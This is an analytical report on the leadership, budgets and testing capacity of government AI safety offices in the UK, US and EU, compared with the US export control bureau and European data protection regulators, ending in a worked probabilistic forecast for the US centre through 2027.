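The UK institute divided leadership among several people. Ian Hogarth, its chair since 2023, was a technology investor. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to lead research. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, became chief technology officer and also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became interim director.

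No single person needed to have all of technical skill, ministers' trust and knowledge of the industry. Hogarth told Transformer that the founders set up the institute to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy and work like "great startups within government". Having an investor as chair made that easier to arrange, and the director, a former private secretary, knew which permissions the institute would need.

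The institute had only an interim director in spring 2026, when it carried out its best-known evaluation, of Claude Mythos Preview. It was therefore no better off than the US centre in permanent leadership. But Transformer judged that the institute appeared to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, that its findings fed into regulation, and that it worked with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre.

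Ministers also deserve some of the credit for this, since they had wanted a strong institute from the start. Given Rishi Sunak's interest in AI, the institute would probably have been capable under several other possible chairs.

### Research on vacancies and leaders

Studies of much larger agencies give some guidance on whether a leader's background or time in the job matters more. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, used the grades that George W. Bush's budget office gave federal programmes for planning, management and results. Programmes run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career officials. Career managers had longer tenures and more experience in the bureau they ran, and both were associated with better grades. Appointees had more education and more private or non-profit management experience, but neither was associated with better grades.

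The study doesn't prove that tenure causes good management, because the White House was grading its own programmes and presidents may send appointees to the ones that are hardest to run. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) used the same kind of grades and found that programmes did worse under appointees who came from a campaign or the party than under other managers. Cairncross, who had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, fits that description.

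Using personnel records from 1977 to 2005, O'Connell (2009) found in *Vacant Offices* that senior posts requiring Senate approval had no confirmed holder 15 to 25 per cent of the time. She argued that such gaps lead to inaction, confuse career staff and make agencies less accountable, but she measured how often they happen, not how much harm they do. At those rates, a year with an acting head is ordinary for the US government and is weak evidence about any one office.

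Presidents also leave posts empty on purpose. Kinane (2021), in *Control without Confirmation*, examined vacancies across US executive departments over about four decades and argued that an empty post or a temporary appointee can suit a president better than a confirmed one. The US centre's director doesn't need Senate approval, but the same reasoning applies. A White House that manages the centre through its own staff has less need for a strong director, which may explain the long search for one. Nothing suggests that the Commission in Brussels wanted its safety unit leaderless, so the empty post there mostly reflected slow recruitment.

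The clearest causal evidence comes from Brazil. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it had narrowly lost. Such towns should be alike in other respects, so later differences are probably due to the change of party. The winners replaced more staff well below the mayor, including in schools, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, a small loss. Schools outside the mayor's control showed no such effect.

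*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) found little sign that changing the chief executive of an English public hospital changed how the hospital performed. A testing office with a few dozen people is far smaller than a hospital, so one leader could matter more there, or less if everything depends on a handful of specialists.

The record of the three offices is consistent with these findings. Since 2024, four leadership changes or gaps have given reason to expect a weaker office and are old enough to check: Kelly's exit, Burns's removal, the EU's vacancy and the UK's interim director. The office's ability to examine models did not clearly decline in the months after any of them. Four cases are too few to show that the true rate of decline is zero, and at the 95 per cent level they are compatible with a rate of up to about 53 per cent. Raman's time as acting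 head could become the fifth case, but it is too soon to count it.

In forecasts of one to three years, the staff just below the director are therefore a better indicator than the director. The administration has not named the three officials it wants to move, and whether Christiano is one of them matters more to the centre's testing than who eventually replaces Fall. The experiences of Fall and Leung suggest that access to ministers is a better guide to whether anyone acts on a test, but this access can disappear in a week, as Cairncross's did. The most useful thing to find out before the Force's report arrives in February is who took over his part in managing the centre.

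## Two older regulators: export controls and data protection

The AI offices are too young to show what happens several years after a budget rise or a new law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology, and Europe's data protection authorities have longer records. BIS and the US centre both belong to the Department of Commerce and get their money through the same spending bill.

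### The export bureau's budget

BIS's funding grew by $97 million, or 104 per cent, between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). About $58 million of that came in 2022 and 2023, mostly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a new office for the security of technology supply chains.

| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
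| 2024 | about 222 | – | – | 191 |
| 2025 | about 223 | – | – | 191 |
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | – | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414.2 | pending |

Congress ignored the first two requests and held the bureau at $191 million. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of that, which Congress had labelled as emergency money, as Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported that April. If the office never released the money, the bureau had $171 million.

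Weeks after the withholding, the same administration sought an increase rather than further cuts. It asked for $303 million for 2026, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) called the largest increase in the bureau's history. The House committee's bill matched the request, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025).

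Congress eventually provided $235 million, the figure in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. That was 37 per cent more than $171 million and 23 per cent more than the 2025 appropriation, but the increase over 2025 was only 39 per cent of the increase the White House had requested.

For 2027 the House bill again matches the request, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The Senate bill, as summarised by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, provides $414.2 million, which would cover 83 per cent of the requested increase. The House figure was a poor guide in 2026, so the Senate figure is the safer starting point for a forecast, though a stopgap funding bill would override both.

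### More money and fewer people

The budget doubled over those 11 years, but the unit that processes export licences went from 217 funded posts in 2013 to 218 in 2024. Enforcement grew from 171 posts to 247, and the new supply-chain office got 104. Licence applications processed rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023, so the number handled per licensing post rose from about 114 a year to about 174.

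GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS wrote one in 2016 to cover 2018 to 2022, but its budget requests did not mention the plan after 2017. Officials could not show auditors the model behind a 2024 estimate of staffing needs. Budget requests from an agency with these gaps are better evidence of what its leaders want than of what the work requires.

By April 2026 the bureau had lost 101 people, or 19 per cent of its staff, since 2024, according to a Bloomberg story carried in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The percentage fits GAO's count of 52 vacancies among 585 posts, which implies 533 people at the end of fiscal 2024 and about 432 after the losses.

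Nearly a fifth of the licensing unit had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of its 12 most senior roles had changed hands since the start of 2025. About half of the supply-chain office's roughly 85 people had left, and its director, Liz Cannon, resigned under pressure in January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. That same month, Congress was approving a budget increase of nearly a quarter.

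Most of the 2026 money was for enforcement. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that it aimed to add 100 staff by July, which would roughly restore the old headcount but would not replace the licensing expertise. In written testimony to a House committee in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said the 2027 request would increase enforcement from 299 posts to 669 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). He did not give the number of people in those posts.

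The same problem affects the count of inspectors abroad. BIS had 12 officers overseas in mid-2025, posted in cities such as Beijing, Dubai and Istanbul, and asked for 18 more. Reuters reported that year that posts in China were empty. In his 2026 testimony, Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, with a target of 65. If all 25 were in place, the number had doubled in about a year, but he may have been counting funded posts, whether or not they were filled.

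### Slower licences

The bureau's output did not follow its budget in any simple way. The table mixes fiscal and calendar years because BIS does.

| | 2013 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | – | about 30,500 |
| Average processing time, days | – | 38 | 60 | 62 |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 | over 1,440 | 1,840 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | – | 142 |

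The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, which BIS often refuses to grant. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the bureau in July that its work seemed to have ground to a halt. She cited the rise from 38 days to 62, a fall in applications processed, and the absence of any additions to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. She also asked whether Kessler was personally reviewing licences.

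The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 complicates her argument. It gives the 2024 average as 60 days, which would mean that 22 of the 24 extra days came before President Trump took office. That would fit a licensing unit whose workload had been growing for a decade without extra posts. But the 60-day figure favors the current leadership, and outsiders could not check it against a report for 2024 because the bureau had not published one by April 2026. Warren was still asking for that report in July.

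The average can also hide long waits. BIS pointed out that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit in its rules. But if, to use invented numbers, 80 per cent of applications took 30 days and the rest took 190, the average would be 62 days even though one application in five took more than twice the limit. The average also excludes applications that officials never decide.

Exporters' accounts point to a long tail of this kind. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the think tank CSIS, 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and firms with delayed applications had more reason to reply. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) mentions applications pending for one to two years. Its respondents mostly recalled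 waits of one to three months for similar licences under earlier administrations.

Policy decisions probably explain more of the 2025 delays than staff losses do. BIS stopped processing new applications in February 2025 and then lifted and reimposed the pause several times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). Bloomberg's sources said Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence. The bureau's defenders blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent drop in applications. But Bloomberg's sources said the number of licences processed fell by about 25 per cent, so the backlog grew if both figures are right.

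Some of the slowness was deliberate. BIS said it had approved 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, and that the Biden administration had approved more than 2,100. Fewer approvals can mean stricter control, but a long delay for a routine sale to Canada or Japan does not make anyone safer. The chip industry's trade association measured an average delay of 76 days for chip exports to such allies in early 2025.

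A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will add to the licensing queue. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions, and for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The 2027 budget request would add only 38 technical posts to the licensing unit, compared with 370 for enforcement. Waiting times are therefore unlikely to fall much in 2027, whatever total Congress approves.

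### Penalties from old cases

BIS's best evidence of improvement is in enforcement. It reported $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Kessler told Congress that the increase resulted from a tougher administration.

Single cases account for much of that change. Of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, $95 million came from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. Without Cadence, civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $13 million in 2025. The 2024 total was also unusually low. In April 2023, one settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate brought in $300 million.

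Large cases also take years. BIS sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021 and settled in July 2025, 53 months later. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, received a subpoena from federal prosecutors in August 2022 and settled with BIS for $252 million in February 2026, 42 months later. Both investigations began before most of the agents funded in 2022–23 could have gained experience. At that pace, the agents BIS hired in 2026 would bring in their first very large penalties around 2030.

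Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said each agent had brought in an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, and each post in its 2026 request cost about $470,000. But with about 150 investigators, penalties came to roughly $107,000 per investigator in 2024 and $2.2 million in 2025, still below the average. New agents could therefore pay for themselves over a decade but not in every budget year.

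Smaller enforcement work responds sooner to funding. Checks on foreign buyers rose by about 28 per cent in fiscal 2025, two to three years after the Ukraine funding, although the budget that year was flat or reduced. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, while detentions of suspect shipments stayed at about 700. A lag of two to three years is plausible for inspections, but one year's increase is not enough to establish it.

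At the start of fiscal 2024, the most useful indicator for a forecaster would have been the licensing unit's workload per post. It suggested that licence processing would slow, and according to BIS's own figures it did within about a year. The overall budget would have been falsely reassuring, because almost none of its growth had gone to licensing.

Workload would not have predicted the pauses of 2025, which were Kessler's review of individual licences and the halt in additions to the Entity List. The Senate Banking Committee letter cites a Reuters report that the bureau held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Adding a flagged company to the list takes few staff, so budgets and headcounts could not have predicted that choice. The most useful signal of large penalties was the subpoenas, which both companies disclosed to shareholders before they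 settled.

### Ireland's budget and its fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It lets national authorities fine companies up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under its "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads any cross-border case. Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and many other technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the main regulator for much of the industry.

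Ireland's government began raising the commission's budget, which was under €2 million in 2014, before the law applied. The figures below are rounded, and the fines are those the commission announced against large technology companies each year.

| Year | Budget, € millions | Staff at year end | Fines, € millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8 | 85 | 0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 110 | 0 |
| 2019 | 15 | 140 | 0 |
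| 2020 | 17 | 145 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 19 | 190 | 225 |
| 2022 | 23 | 195 | 687 |
| 2023 | 26 | 210 | 1,940 |
| 2024 | 28 | 250 | 652 |

Between 2017 and 2020 the budget more than doubled, but the only large technology company fined was Twitter, for €450,000. The first fine above €100 million, against WhatsApp, came in September 2021, more than three years after the law took effect. Fines totalled €1.94 billion in 2023, including a record €1.2 billion for Meta over transfers of data to the United States. A forecaster who judged the budget increases by the fines issued by the end of 2020 would have called them a failure and would have had to reverse that judgement two years later.

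Fines also overstate what the commission had achieved by then. Companies appealed most of the large ones, and the commission had collected well under 1 per cent of the total by the end of 2024. Orders to change a practice can take effect sooner. Meta, for example, changed the legal basis for its personalised advertising in 2023, after an Irish decision that January.

### The same complaint in Paris and Dublin

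On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's group noyb filed four similar complaints accusing Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to consent. The French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019, about eight months after the complaint. The other three complaints, against Meta's services, went to Ireland's regulator, which announced its decisions in January 2023, after 55 months.

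The CNIL had more people, about 200 in 2018 compared with Ireland's 110, and a budget of roughly €18 million. But it could act so fast mainly because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question, which meant the one-stop shop did not apply and France could act alone. Its December 2020 fines on Google and Amazon over cookies rested on a separate privacy law that the one-stop shop does not cover.

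By 2023 the CNIL had about 290 staff and a budget of about €26 million, much the same as Ireland's. Its largest GDPR fine was still the one it imposed on Google in 2019, when it had about 200 staff, although it had since imposed larger fines over cookies. Luxembourg's authority, with about 50 staff, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, then the largest GDPR fine. Across these three authorities, size did not predict who would impose large fines or when.

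A final fine can also be much smaller than the one announced. In July 2019 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, then still part of the European system, announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million for a data breach. It imposed a fine of £20 million in October 2020, after the airline had made its case and the pandemic had grounded most of its flights. A forecaster who recorded the July figure would have overstated the fine by a factor of about nine.

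### Why the fines took so long

Critics blamed the Irish commission's lack of will. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that the commission had left 98 per cent of the major cases referred to it unresolved, and the European Parliament called that year for legal action against Ireland. Critics could also point to rulings by the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities settle disputes. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but the Board's ruling led to a fine of €225 million. In the Meta data-transfer case, Ireland had proposed no fine.

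The commissioner at the time, Helen Dixon, argued that her office had to follow fair procedures and produce decisions that courts would uphold. Irish law separates the investigation from the decision, and companies could comment at several stages. Facebook's 2020 court challenge to the commission's preliminary decision on data transfers failed, but it delayed the inquiry by about eight months. The commission also had to send its draft decisions to the other authorities, which could object and take the dispute to the Board.

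The dates help to weigh these explanations.

| Case | Start to draft decision | Draft to announced decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency | 24 months | 9 months | 33 months |
| Meta, consent complaints | 41 months | 14 months | 55 months |

In both cases about three-quarters of the time passed before Ireland sent a draft to its counterparts. Most of the delay was therefore in Dublin, though the cross-border dispute procedure added months. That partly supports the critics, although the time in Dublin includes the companies' replies and the work of a growing office on a new law with no precedents. The one-stop shop also contributed to the delay by sending so many of the largest cases to one authority.

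In May 2018, the best signal would have been the rule assigning cases to authorities, combined with a list of company headquarters. From these, a forecaster could have predicted a backlog in Ireland and faster action wherever an authority could avoid the one-stop shop. They could not have predicted the size of the eventual fines, since few people expected the Board to raise them so much. The rule would also have given little warning about Luxembourg. Budgets would have shown only that governments meant to take the law seriously.

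Governments have since tried to speed up the procedure. From 2027, an EU regulation adopted in late 2025 will give authorities about 15 months to reach a draft decision in most new cross-border cases. This deadline is a better reason to expect faster decisions than another increase in Ireland's budget would be.

### How far the comparison holds for AI offices

Among the AI offices, only the EU's can punish companies as these regulators can. The regulators' long delay between funding and fines is therefore a poor guide to how soon the British and American offices can test models. A test needs no hearing or appeal, and the UK institute reported pre-deployment tests within a year of its first funding.

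The AI Office avoids Ireland's queue because it is the only authority for general-purpose models, but it will still have to hear the companies and defend its decisions in the EU's courts. The closest precedent is probably the Commission's case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic around the turn of the year and takes as long, the first AI Act fine would come around the start of 2029. Forecasters should therefore expect no fine within one year but allow for one within three.

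Technical specialists are scarce in all these offices. The browser company Brave found in 2020 that only five of 28 national data protection authorities had more than ten. BIS had 33 technical staff to advise about 150 investigators on whether goods needed a licence. The AI offices depend even more on a few people, so departures are probably a greater risk to them than they have been to BIS.

In both BIS licensing and pre-release testing, officials assess a technology that a company is waiting to sell. But an exporter cannot ship without a licence, so delays lead to surveys, angry letters and congressional hearings. A developer under a voluntary agreement can release its model without waiting. If the US centre lost a fifth of its testers, some models would be released with less examination, and the developers would have no reason to complain. Industry complaints are therefore a useful signal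 of strained capacity at BIS, but a lack of complaints at the US centre would not show that it has enough testers.

Slow enforcement could still work in data protection because the companies and their practices lasted. In December 2024, Ireland fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach. Regulators have less time to act on chip exports. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would drop the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports worldwide, and it formally replaced the rule 18 months later. Developers may release several generations of models in that time, so an AI office that took 18 months to evaluate a model would probably deliver its findings after most users had switched to a newer one.

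## A worked forecast for the US centre

The signals suggest that the US centre will change little by 31 December 2027. A forecast made in early December 2026 would give it about 27 technical staff on that date, a 35 per cent chance of having a permanent director, and a 28 per cent chance of having published, during 2027, a test of a frontier model that it examined before release. Several inputs are guesses, but a reader can replace any of them and see how much the forecast changes.

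### The questions

Two people who disagree about the centre should be able to settle each question the same way.

- How many technical staff will the centre have in post on 31 December 2027? Researchers, engineers and specialists in cyber, biological or chemical risks count, including people on loan from other agencies. Managers and administrators do not.
- For how many frontier models will the centre publish, during 2027, the results of a test that it ran before the model's public release? A joint report with the UK institute counts, but a mention of the centre in a developer's system card does not.
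- Will the centre have a permanent director on 31 December 2027? An acting head does not count.

If another office takes over the centre's testing, that office counts as the centre. The bill to put the centre into law would order a study of moving it out of NIST, according to Transformer.

The staffing question is the hardest to settle, because an official would have to give the number to Congress, auditors or the press. If none does, the fallback is NIST's budget submission in early 2028, which should show the full-time equivalents in NIST's whole AI programme during fiscal 2027. A full-time equivalent is one person's work for a year, so someone who starts three months before the year ends counts as a quarter. The AI programme had 67 full-time equivalents in 2025, and NIST planned 82 for 2026.

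### What the money buys

A forecaster can estimate how many people new funding will add by multiplying the new money by the share spent on staff and dividing by the cost per person. If the centre's funding rose from $10 million to $20 million, and it spent 60 per cent of the increase on staff at $300,000 each, it could hire 20 people. NIST's budget request for 2027 is detailed enough to replace these invented figures.

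| | Illustration | NIST's 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money | $10m | $16.05m |
| Share for staff, in a full year | 60% | 42% |
| Cost per person, with benefits | $300,000 | $199,000 |
| Extra staff | 20 | 34 |
| Extra staff per $10m | 20 | 21 |

NIST would spend a smaller share on staff than in the illustration, but each person would cost less, so the two errors nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining money would pay for contracts, equipment and communications. Of the 34 posts, 29 are technical, including five AI evaluation scientists and two offensive cyber specialists. On those proportions, $10 million would pay for about 18 technical staff.

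Pay is a bigger obstacle than the budget. Under the request, all but three of the posts would pay either $143,913 or $169,279. Federal rules cap most civil service salaries at about $197,000, and raising all 29 technical posts to that level would cost roughly $1.8 million a year, about a tenth of the increase. Leading AI companies would still pay several times more. President Trump also plans to freeze most federal workers' pay at 2026 levels from January 2027 (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*).

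Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants to attract people for "tours of duty" instead, FedScoop reported. That could widen the pool of applicants, but people would leave when their tours ended, so the centre would have to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

### The months before anyone starts

NIST expected the new posts to be empty for an average of a quarter of fiscal 2027, so 34 posts would supply only 25 full-time equivalents. A quarter of a year is close to the federal government's average time to hire, around 100 days in recent years. But the estimate assumes the money would be available from 1 October 2026, and Congress still has not provided it.

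In the middle case, Trump signs a full-year bill on 1 April 2027. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected a stopgap until February or March, according to Trapnell. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) interprets the White House's request for exceptions up to 31 March as a sign that the talks will run that long. Democrats will control both chambers by then but will still need 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, as Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out.

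The money then has to reach the centre. The review of NIST's 2026 spending plan, which was already on Gates and Szakal's timeline on 27 March, took at least 144 days. The middle case allows 90 days, ending on 30 June. Hiring takes another 100 days, so the first recruits start on 8 October. If NIST hires in three equal batches two months apart, the last batch arrives in February 2028, too late to count.

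Some of the money may also never arrive. Late in a fiscal year, the White House can propose cancelling funds and hold them back until they expire, a tactic known as a pocket rescission. Akin expects the incoming Democratic chairs of the appropriations committees to insist on restricting it.

The size of the increase is a separate guess. BIS, the export control bureau, got 39 per cent of the increase requested for 2026, after getting none in the two years before. The same share for the centre would be $6.3 million, enough for 13 posts, 11 of them technical.

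The spending bill is also tight. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion. That is about 2 per cent less than the 2026 total of $82.6 billion given by the Congressional Research Service (2026), if the two totals count the same accounts. The committee also set aside substantial extra money for the 2030 census, which the Commerce Department runs.

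Two of the three batches would put seven or eight of the 11 technical recruits in post by the end of 2027. But the EU AI Office added only about 20 of a planned 35 people in its last expansion, and if the US centre fell short by the same proportion, it would have about four of the recruits in post by then.

### Low, middle and high

The natural base rate for staffing is no change, since the EU's safety unit and the UK institute's budget have both been roughly level recently. The centre's current number of technical staff is uncertain. Its $11 million in base funding would support about 20 at NIST's rates. The UK institute has about 100 technical staff and more than three times the centre's total staff. If the same ratio holds for technical staff, the centre has at most about 33. The middle case starts from 25, because the centre has lost people since that comparison.

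| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's 2027 funding | $10m | $17m | $27m |
| Full-year bill signed | Never | 1 April | 1 March |
| Technical staff, December 2026 | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| Departures | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Replacements | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| New posts filled | 0 | +4 | +24 |
| Technical staff, 31 December 2027 | 16 | 27 | 57 |

All three cases assume that 15 per cent of staff leave during the year. The low and middle cases also assume that two of the three officials the White House wants to bring closer are technical staff and will leave. The high case assumes that Congress funds the whole request, that a spending plan is ready within the 45 days the 2026 law allowed, and that NIST fills 83 per cent of the new technical posts, the ratio of full-time equivalents to posts in its AI programme in 2025.

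Congress funded the Commerce Department with stopgap measures for all of one of the past three fiscal years, so the low case's budget has about a one-in-three chance. The high case has perhaps a 5 per cent chance because it requires several things to go right at once. Allowing for outcomes that mix elements of different columns, the centre has about a 30 per cent chance of ending 2027 with more than 30 technical staff and a 20 per cent chance of ending it with fewer than 20.

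The centre now has between 20 and 33 people, and that uncertainty matters more in the middle case than the net gain of two. A reliable current headcount would improve this forecast more than most news from Congress would.

### Published tests

In the past three years, the centre has published tests of models that it saw before release only in 2024, when it reported on two. That is a raw rate of one year in three. Laplace's rule corrects for the small sample by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives two in five, or 40 per cent.

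| Evidence | Change in points | Chance of at least one in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Record from 2024 to 2026 | – | 40% |
| White House halt to publication | −22 | 18% |
| Agreements with five developers instead of two | +4 | 22% |
| Pressure from both parties in Congress | +6 | 28% |

The large cut to the forecast reflects the chance that the halt will last. If it lasts through 2027, the chance of a published pre-release test is perhaps 5 per cent, since officials could still make an exception. If they lift it early enough, the chance is about 50 per cent. There is a 30 per cent chance that they will, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50, or about 18 per cent.

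The agreements add only a little to the forecast because the centre already had access to unreleased models in 2025, when it published nothing about them. Congress gets slightly more weight because both Republican and Democratic members have asked for the reports, and committees under Democratic control will be able to demand documents.

The most likely number of models is therefore zero, and three would be high. NIST estimates that the centre would publish four test reports in fiscal 2027 without extra money, but that figure is probably too high for this forecast because it also covers models tested after release. In 2026 the centre published at least three reports on Chinese models, none of which would count here.

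### A permanent director

The centre had a permanent director for about 15 of the 34 months from February 2024 to early December 2026, or 44 per cent of the time. Under the Trump administration the share is about 16 per cent.

| Evidence | Change in points | Chance of a permanent director |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time since February 2024 | – | 44% |
| Shorter tenures under this administration | −14 | 30% |
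| Thirteen months left to find someone | +8 | 38% |
| White House managing the centre itself | −3 | 35% |

The 14-point cut lowers the estimate from 44 to 30, the average of 44 and 16, because the administration's own record is more relevant but covers less time. The eight points account for the last long gap, which lasted 14 months after Elizabeth Kelly left. The current gap, if still open, would reach 17 months at the end of 2027.

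As a check, suppose there is a 65 per cent chance that the White House names someone by then and a 55 per cent chance that the person is still in the job on the last day. Multiplying the two gives 36 per cent. The second number is low because the past two directors lasted four days and about three months.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, is a useful comparison. It has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*. The first nominee withdrew in April 2026 after the nomination stalled in the Senate, and Trump named another in November.

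The White House could fill the centre's post much faster because the Senate has no vote on it. But federal law limits how long an acting official can hold a Senate-confirmed post, and CyberScoop reported that CISA's acting director was running out of days. The centre has no such deadline, so NIST's director, Arvind Raman, can go on running it as long as the White House likes.

### One decision behind several signals

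The 2027 request includes a $16 million increase, 34 new posts and a target of eight published reports instead of four. All three come from one White House decision to ask for a bigger centre, so they are one sign of growth rather than separate signs in budget, hiring and output. If Congress refuses the money, the centre won't get the new posts or publish the extra reports.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25 per cent chance that the centre will grow (odds of 1 to 3) and thinks each signal is twice as likely to appear if growth is coming as if it is not. A forecaster who treats the three signals as independent would double the odds three times, to 8 to 3, or 73 per cent. If all three reflect the same decision, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. The correct figure may be a little higher than 40 per cent, because a detailed hiring plan suggests that officials took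 the decision seriously.

Bad signals also overlap. Under one White House, the centre lost a director after four days, came under joint management by presidential aides and had to stop publishing. The White House's management of the centre lowers the director forecast by only three points, because the administration's short tenures already reflect much of the same wish for control.

A forecaster can avoid counting the same evidence twice by asking whether each new signal would have appeared without the decision behind the previous one. A budget increase that Congress enacted over White House objections would pass this test. A job advertisement for posts in the president's budget request would mostly fail it, though it would show that hiring had begun.

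The overlap also affects the chance of several outcomes happening together. If the three good outcomes (more than 30 technical staff, at least one published pre-release test and a permanent director) were independent, the chance of all three would be about 3 per cent and the chance of none about 33 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 30 per cent chance that the government wants a strong, public centre in 2027, and that each good outcome has a 60 per cent chance if it does. To keep the overall forecasts unchanged, each has to be much less likely if it does not. The chance of all three then rises to 7 per cent and the chance of none to 40 per cent.

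### After the Hugging Face breach

A sudden event can overturn a forecast built from trends. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that AI legislation might stall for a while and then move quickly after "some scary thing happens". The breach that OpenAI disclosed shortly afterwards, in July 2026, was an early test of that idea.

Jay Obernolte estimated both before and after the disclosure that the centre needs about $100 million a year, but his bill stayed at $20 million. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a House rule stopped larger sums from being formally proposed, because bills could not authorise more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, then $20 million. Obernolte's own explanation was the lack of a cost estimate. If the House rule also applied, a better estimate would not have been enough to raise the figure.

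Congress then had a chance to provide more money, but the stopgap that the House passed on 1 September, six weeks after the disclosure, kept most programmes, including the centre, near their 2026 funding. The White House's list of exceptions for the next stopgap was another chance to add money, but the items that Akin describes include nothing for the centre.

Political interest did grow. In October Rounds and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A month later Rounds, speaking as an appropriator, expected only a stopgap, so he could support more testing and still have no spending bill to fund it.

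BIS had more success getting funding after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Congress was already passing large emergency spending bills. A shock is therefore more likely to increase an office's funding when Congress is already considering a bill that could include the money.

Shocks also change the answers to the three questions at different speeds. Hiring with new money takes about six months, so an incident after June 2027 could hardly raise the centre's headcount by the end of that year unless other agencies lent people. The White House can lift or tighten the halt on publication in a day and remove a director within a week.

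Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of another incident as serious as the July breach in 2027, a 20 per cent chance that Congress responds with the full increase, and a 50 per cent chance that it does so early enough. Together, these give a 6 per cent chance of about 24 extra technical staff. This raises the average forecast by one or two people and does not change the middle case, but it makes a very large centre more plausible.

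### How well people forecast questions like these

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. Many were about whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On these, the experts did worse than if they had assigned each outcome an equal probability, and simple statistical extrapolation was more accurate than they were. These results are a good reason to start with a base rate and make only small adjustments.

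The best forecasters clearly beat the average in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, but most of those questions closed within a year. This forecast covers a slightly longer period, the 13 months to the end of 2027, and the centre depends on a few officials whose decisions are hard to predict, so the forecast calls for some caution.

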